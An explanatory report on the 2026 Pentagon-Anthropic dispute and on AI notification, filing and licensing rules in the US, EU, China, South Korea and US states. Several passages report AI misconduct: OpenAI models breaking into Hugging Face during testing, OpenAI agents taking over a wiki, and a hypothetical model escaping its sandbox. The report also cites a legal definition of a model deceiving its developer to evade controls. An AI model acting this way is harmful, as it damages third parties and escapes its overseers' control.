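In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept a contract "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave the company three days to agree on February 24, 2026. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk,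 or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the designation implies that the company endangers national security, while compelling it to provide Claude implies that it is essential to national security.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days.

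Congress passed the law behind the designation in 2010 for a much narrower purpose, to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems through equipment the Pentagon bought. Under the law, the Pentagon can exclude a risky supplier from sensitive systems but cannot forbid contractors to deal with that supplier elsewhere.

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", so most of the loss would come from other business. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

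#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it sued in both San Francisco and Washington because the Pentagon had made two designations under different statutes.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and misused the 2010 law. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, and by then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The memorandum's author had also weakened it on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, when he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

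The Washington appeals court was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).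 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November.

The judges were partly assessing different risks. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, while Katsas was concerned about what the company might build into the model beforehand. The second risk is harder to rule out, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it.

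Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Defense Department work. It cannot make those contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, and the agencies that Lin ruled against cannot carry out Trump's ban.

Lin's decision would give only limited protection to a developer that refused a review. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California based its free-speech ruling on Anthropic's public statements and accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors. A company that quietly declined a review and then lost a contract would have a weaker free-speech claim than one that had objected publicly. The ruling on fair process would help either company if officials labeled it a security risk without hearing from it first.

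### How military purchasing rewards cooperation

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum that gives developers a commercial reason to cooperate. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay". It gives them until October 3 to revise their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt models from several vendors. The aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

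A developer that wants government business gains by showing its models early, since the agencies reviewing them include likely customers. The NSA, for example, decides which models are covered and also wants to use them. A reluctant developer also has rivals for that business. In May 2026, eight AI companies agreed to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

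The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations linked this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to a summary by Fudan University. If a company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts and its work as a subcontractor as far as the law permits. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. In *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected the policies to become contract requirements.

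Declining a review under Executive Order 14409 would probably not trigger that clause by itself. The memorandum does not mention the review, its instruction to provide models "without delay" is addressed to agencies, and one refusal is not a repeated pattern. But the memorandum does not define "pattern of conduct", and it gives companies no right they can enforce in court. It also lets agencies end contracts "for convenience", without showing that the company broke any term, so a developer that lost a contract would struggle to prove that its refusal was the reason.

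The government's need for good models also gives developers some bargaining power. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation of Anthropic in court, the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use Claude Mythos Preview. A company with the best model is in a stronger position to refuse than one whose product is easy to replace. That advantage will shrink if the government buys from several vendors.

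### What developers gain by taking part

A developer that briefs officials before launch can hear their objections while it is still easy to respond. OpenAI learned that officials wanted a limited release of GPT-5.6 before any customer had the model, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 when customers were already using it. But officials had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards, so early contact doesn't guarantee a warning.

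Taking part can also make a launch date more predictable. OpenAI accepted a limited preview of GPT-5.6 and launched the model publicly less than two weeks later. But that deal covered only one model, and developers cannot count on the next limited preview being as short.

If someone later misuses a reviewed model, its developer can point out that officials examined it and did not object. This protects the developer politically, but the order gives it no immunity from lawsuits. The White House has also insisted that release decisions belong to the companies, which leaves them with the blame if a decision turns out badly.

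The memorandum also offers practical help to "willing" companies. Agencies can share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, join attacks that test a model's defences, and strengthen data centre security. A developer worried about foreign spies stealing its model weights could not easily buy all of this elsewhere. The offer does not depend on joining the review, though cooperating on one is likely to make the other easier.

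### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amodei signed four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

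The document has two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
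2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions that its measures could eventually become law, but the signatories committed to them either way.

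No regulator enforces any of this. Mascellino reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump wants AI companies to police themselves. The auditor's reports could still have some influence on a company, because directors who ignored a written warning would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't known. That depends on the auditor being independent and having enough access to find the problem.

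None of the four layers involves a government test, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still decline every request under Executive Order 14409.

### Choice or coercion

OpenAI described its limited release of GPT-5.6 as voluntary, and the White House has denied that developers need its permission to launch. Some companies welcomed the order, including Google, whose head of public affairs, Kent Walker, called it an "important step forward", according to AFP (2026). The industry had also helped to shape it. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), described the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 as the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight.

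Critics say the government can use its other powers to pressure developers. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, said officials were turning existing legal authorities into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, made a similar charge. On this view, officials don't need to threaten anyone, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension of Anthropic's models might affect companies' compliance with the order.

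Companies' actions give each side some support, depending on the request. For testing, there is fairly good evidence that developers had a free choice. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it in August 2024, well before the supply-chain designations or the export-control order. Meta kept releasing models while it delayed signing an agreement, and no penalty is publicly known. Officials may have worried less about Meta's models than about Mythos, but the delay at least shows that a large developer can hold off officials for a while.

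The argument that the government coerced developers is stronger for limits on release. Two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline, OpenAI let officials approve its first GPT-5.6 customers, though it said publicly that it did not want such a process to become the norm. In the spring, Anthropic had waited about a month to expand Project Glasswing after the White House objected. Officials cited no statute that required either company to comply. Both companies had their own security reasons for caution, so fear of reprisal was probably not the only motive. But given its public complaint, OpenAI probably would not have chosen the same arrangement if officials had not asked.

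Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can survive a refusal if it has enough money and other customers. It won temporary relief from Judge Lin in 27 days but waited six months for her final ruling, and the Washington case has lasted longer. A small developer that depended on one federal contract might not survive that long.

Officials could make refusal a more realistic choice by promising not to count it against a developer when they award contracts or decide on export controls. The order contains no such promise. Even with one, officials could still restrict a model they had good reason to think dangerous, but they would have to justify the restriction by the danger, not the refusal.

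### Developers outside the arrangement

The US government has much less influence over foreign developers. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba have no Pentagon contracts to lose, and they have little reason to comply with a White House request because they answer to the Chinese government. All six companies that signed the September accord are American. A developer in an allied country has more reason to cooperate if it sells to American agencies.

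American publishers of open-weight models are subject to US law, but the August framework does not cover their models, so they have no review to refuse. Officials could still press them informally or cancel their government contracts. An export-control order would work only if officials issued it before the model was published.

The exemption also lets a developer avoid the review by publishing a model's weights. Few companies would give away an expensive frontier model just to escape 30 days of testing, since competitors could then offer the same model to customers. But if a company already planned to publish, the exemption removes officials' only formal chance to examine the model while they could still ask for changes.

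## Notification and filing laws in Europe, Asia and US states

A developer can legally decline a review under Executive Order 14409, but the European Union, China, South Korea and California require developers of some models to give officials information. New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. Most of these laws require developers to notify an authority but not to get its consent. The exception is China, where the government calls the system "filing" but a company cannot open a chatbot to the public until officials have accepted its file.

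The laws also use different criteria for which models they cover. The US order's criterion is hacking ability, and the Chinese rules' is whether a model is offered to the public. The other four laws start with the computing power used in training, a measure that can miss capable models.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, officials presume that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can change the threshold as technology develops.

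The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The quoted wording can bring the deadline forward by months. *Recital 112*, a part of the act's preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes a lot of planning and that developers allocate computing power in advance. A company that has reserved enough for 10^25 operations may therefore have to give notice before training begins.

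The notice comes early, but it only has to show that the model meets the condition, which a developer can do with a calculation of computing power. Under the US order, officials may hear of a model much later, but they can then use it themselves.

A developer may argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. The US order provides neither a way to challenge the NSA director's decision nor a public list.

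#### Continuing duties and the model report

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out what the developer of a systemic-risk model must do:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the buildings and machines that hold it

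The act leaves most detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signing makes it easier to demonstrate compliance, but a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

Under the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the day the model goes on the EU market. The report describes the model, the developer's tests and safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the AI Office already has an interim version, the developer can sometimes send the full one up to 15 business days later. The office does not have to approve the report, so the developer can launch the model the day it hands the report over.

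The Code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

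#### Powers since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. For models released before August 2, 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

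The Commission can also have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model before any harm occurs. Developers do not need its permission to launch, so the act is a notification regime backed by a power to intervene. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

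The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus. The Omnibus postponed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The 10^25 threshold and the two-week deadline remain unchanged in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026.

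#### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, outlined the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release.

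According to Euractiv, the European Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and only some developers of the most advanced models about security. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received requests after a series of incidents, and its headline makes the safety inquiry look larger than it was. A company that ignores a first request can expect a second, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

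The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Virkkunen disclosed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

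By late November the Commission was asking both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also summarised an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who warned that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has had the legal power to check these claims since August, so the signatories are mainly asking for staff and equipment.

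#### Two incidents that tested the reporting duty

The first was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during testing. Hugging Face found that the attacker had taken tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The AI Act probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably applies. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The company notified the EU anyway, according to Euractiv. The European Commission has published guidelines on how it reads the act, but its *General FAQ* acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice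 can settle such a question.

The second incident began in the spring, when OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki. They left one another about 18,000 posts there over two months. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5, weeks after its leaders had learned of it, and has since filed an incident report, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

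The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered what the agents were doing. A shorter deadline would not have led to earlier discovery, because the period starts only when the developer learns of the activity.

### China's filing system

China regulates public AI services rather than the underlying models. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to systems kept for research or internal use. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly to include ordinary public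 chatbots, regardless of how much computing went into them.

A developer goes through these steps:

1. It tests its own service and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials examine the documents and try the service themselves. They can send the file back for corrections.
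4. The national office reviews the file and, if it accepts it, issues a number and adds the service to a public list.

If a model has already been through this process, a company that builds an app on it usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

The regulator's technical requirements of February 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, listed 31 risks for the assessment to cover, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. The developer needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In samples from separate sets, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A model could pass these tests even if it was highly capable of hacking.

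#### How long approval takes

The *Interim Measures* set no time limit, but they refer to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see in a feed. Those rules give officials 30 working days to process a complete file. That period does not include the time a developer spends preparing its tests or correcting a file that officials have sent back, so the whole process can take several months.

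The search company Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, but opened it to everyone only on August 31, after regulators approved it. The wait lasted 168 days, though the *Interim Measures* were in force for only the last 16. Developers now know the requirements in advance, which should save time.

#### Why the filing works like a licence

Under the 2022 rules, a company files details of its algorithm with officials within ten working days of launching it. For a public chatbot, however, officials test the service first, and the company must wait for a filing number before opening it. If officials do not accept the filing, the company cannot lawfully launch the chatbot, so the filing is in effect a licence.

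Officials can also act later by ordering a provider to correct a violation or suspend its service, or by having foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

The regulator announced that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, so requiring approval before launch has not kept Chinese companies from bringing hundreds of AI services to market. It is hard to tell whether the review made those services safer, because the public list includes only services that passed and does not show how many companies failed, gave up or changed a model to pass. The measures also do not clearly cover open-weight models, because publishing weights for download may not count as providing a service. Foreign users and attackers can then run a model without using the version that Chinese officials tested.

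### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 requires developers of AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting an incident.

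South Korea's enforcement decree sets the computing threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The system must also use the most advanced technology and be able to seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Few models meet all these conditions, so for most developers the act's other duties matter more. Anyone offering generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with it and must label what it produces. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country.

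The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, but the company does not need approval to launch. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A developer that neglects its safety duties faces that fine only if it also defies an order to correct the problem. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there is little evidence so far of how the law works when enforced.

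### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). It remained in force after Trump's December 2025 order against burdensome state AI laws because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

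SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. It distinguishes between frontier developers, which have trained such a model or started to, and large frontier developers, which also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) groups the main duties under four documents:

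- A frontier AI framework, published on the developer's website, explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Only large developers need one, and they must review it every year.
- A transparency report, published by the time a new model becomes available, describes the model and its intended uses. Large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
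- Summaries of the risks from models used inside the company go to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This duty too applies only to large developers.
- Reports of critical safety incidents go to the same office.

The third document gives the state some information about models that a developer never plans to release, which Executive Order 14409 does not cover. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the office to limit these reports to staff with "a specific need to know", and each incident report must specify whether internal use of a model was involved.

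#### Which incidents count

According to the California State Assembly, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it to a suitable authority, such as the police.

The enacted text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk that materialises also counts, which under the law means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Even if nobody is injured, an incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

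The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, caused no known damage on that scale and happened during a test. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the break-in. Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before signing this one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, considers the narrower scope a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law.

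#### The first year

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only large developers face it. A company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold takes in more than that in a day. The law probably works mainly through publication, which lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it has promised.

In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A court would have to decide whether OpenAI violated the California law. But nobody could make a comparable complaint about Executive Order 14409, because neither the government's framework nor any promises made under it are public.

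The incident reports are harder to assess because developers and members of the public submit them through a confidential portal, and Cal OES's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The office describes the portal in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's law as a way to collect evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks them. The report also concludes that California needs stronger means of evaluating models and must ensure that it learns of serious incidents. The law's first year supports that criticism, since it did not cover the year's best-known incident.

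Newsom's administration has since proposed going much further. A state report announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends state baseline standards, mandatory testing by independent bodies during training and after release, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations are not law, but Newsom has signed two narrower bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors.

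### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, the RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and describe their risk assessments when they release a model.

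New York's RAISE Act differs from California's SB 53 mainly in its reporting deadline. A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act gives the state no power to approve a model before launch.

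The law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so there is no record to judge yet. Most companies that must follow it will already have written similar documents for California. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

### Britain's voluntary testing

The United Kingdom has no law requiring developers to notify the government of a frontier model or wait for approval. Its AI Security Institute tests models only if their developers agree, so the White House could interrupt the institute's access to new American models in September 2026 by asking the companies to withhold them.

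### One model under every regime

Suppose Alder, the imaginary American company, trains a second model, Birch, using 5 × 10^25 operations. Birch is better at finding software flaws than any model on sale. Alder has annual revenue of $2 billion, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and wants to release Birch to the public worldwide on July 1, 2027.

On January 11, 2027, Alder reserves the computing power. It now knows that Birch will exceed 10^25 operations, so it must notify the Commission by January 25, before training starts on February 1. Suppose instead that Alder waited until Birch passed 10^25. If training takes 60 days at a steady pace, that would happen a fifth of the way through, on February 12. The notice would then be due by February 26, with more than half of the training left.

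Alder can ask the federal government whether Birch counts as a covered model, and the NSA director will probably decide that it does. Alder may decline to take part at all, but if it accepts every invitation, officials get the model on May 2 and the trusted partners get it on June 1.

Preparing to launch in China takes the longest. Alder would probably have to work with a Chinese company that runs the service, and that company should file months before July. If officials have not accepted the filing by July, Birch cannot launch in China, even if it is on sale everywhere else.

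Birch triggers no frontier duties in South Korea, California or New York because it used half the computing power needed to meet their thresholds. In the table, "nobody" means nobody under that regime.

| Regime | What triggers a duty | Who is told | When | Who can stop release | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Training above 10^25 operations | The Commission's AI Office | Notice by January 25; model report by July 1 | No consent needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | That Birch is on the systemic-risk list; a summary of its training data |
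| China | Opening a chatbot to the public | The provincial and national internet regulator | Before launch, allowing several months | The regulator, by not accepting the file | The service's name, provider and filing number |
| South Korea | Offering generative AI; Birch is below the safety threshold | Users | By launch | Nobody in advance; the ministry can order a violation to stop | That the service uses generative AI |
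| California | Nothing; Birch is below 10^26 | Nobody | Never | Nobody | Nothing |
| New York | Nothing; Birch is below 10^26 | Nobody | Never | Nobody | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | The AI Security Institute, if Alder agrees | By agreement | Nobody | Any results the institute publishes |
| US federal process | Nothing; the NSA director can label Birch covered because of its hacking skill | The federal government, if Alder agrees | From May 2, for up to 30 days before partners get access | Nobody under the order; the Commerce Department might use export controls | Nothing |

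Only the US process selects Birch because of its dangerous hacking ability, but Alder can refuse to take part. EU law binds Alder, but Alder's first notice to the Commission need not mention hacking. Unless the Commission had asked earlier, it would learn of this ability from the model report, possibly as late as launch day. The Chinese regulator could block Birch, but its published tests focus on the content of a chatbot's answers.

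If Alder had trained Birch with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, a little over twice as many as it actually used, California and New York would have required public reports at launch. South Korea's safety duties might also have applied.

Suppose that on May 20, during a hacking test, the original Birch escapes its sandbox and copies files from a small software company, but nobody is hurt. California's and New York's laws do not apply, since the model is too small, and neither do South Korea's safety duties. China's rules do not apply because the service has not opened. The US order does not require a report. Under the EU's law, Alder could argue that Birch was still in testing and not yet on the market, as with the Hugging Face break-in. Alder would have no clear duty to report the incident under any of these AI rules, though ordinary laws on hacking and personal data might still require it to tell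 someone.

If the same thing happened on July 8, a week after launch, and amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, Alder would have five days from learning of it to tell the AI Office, but it still would not have to tell the US federal government.

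## Proposals to require approval before release

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs government approval before releasing a model, as China requires for public chatbots. No American law requires this for AI models. But by early December 2026, members of Congress had made three proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model, one of which would require approval before the release of any advanced model.

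### The parts of a licence

A working licence has six parts. US approval of new drugs, which Kevin Hassett held up as an example for AI in May, has all of them, mostly under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

1. **A duty to apply.** A company may not sell a new drug across state lines until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves its application.
2. **Stated criteria.** The act lists the grounds for refusal, such as too little evidence that the drug is safe or that it works.
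3. **A deadline.** The FDA has 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, unless the company agrees to wait longer. In practice, it aims to decide on most drugs with a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for urgent ones.
4. **Reasons.** If the FDA will not approve a drug as it stands, it sends the company a letter describing the problems.
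5. **A right of appeal.** The company can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.
6. **A penalty.** Selling an unapproved drug is a crime, with up to a year in prison for a first offence.

The duty to apply and the penalty make a licensing requirement binding, while the other four parts protect the applicant. A government can run a licensing system without those protections, but a company would then not know what it had to prove or how long it would have to wait.

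A power to block releases is weaker than a licensing requirement. A developer that needs a licence cannot launch until officials grant it, and must show that its model is acceptable. If officials have only a blocking power, the developer can launch unless they intervene, and they usually have to show that the model is unacceptable.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has considered such ideas before. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing before release, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

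*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three current proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
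| Trigger | Release of an advanced model | In the July version, training with more than 10^26 operations | Use of a frontier model, inside the company or outside |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Power to block | No release without approval | Government can block a dangerous model | Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model |
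| Timetable | Introduced December 3, 2026 | Summary published November 19, with the text to follow | Emergency powers almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing proposal. Hashim and colleagues wrote that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

#### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would bar states from adding their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports, a clause aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan's revision drops that approach, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

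The July version would have required large developers to file a statement before developing or operating a frontier model. The statement covered only matters such as the company's owners, offices and contacts. Although the requirement resembled a licence, the statement contained nothing about the model that officials could reject.

The stronger part of the July bill was a power to issue emergency orders. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes how it would have worked:

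1. The Commerce Secretary decides provisionally that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and restricts it for up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. To continue, the Secretary must make a written finding. The resulting order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
3. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.
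4. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed.

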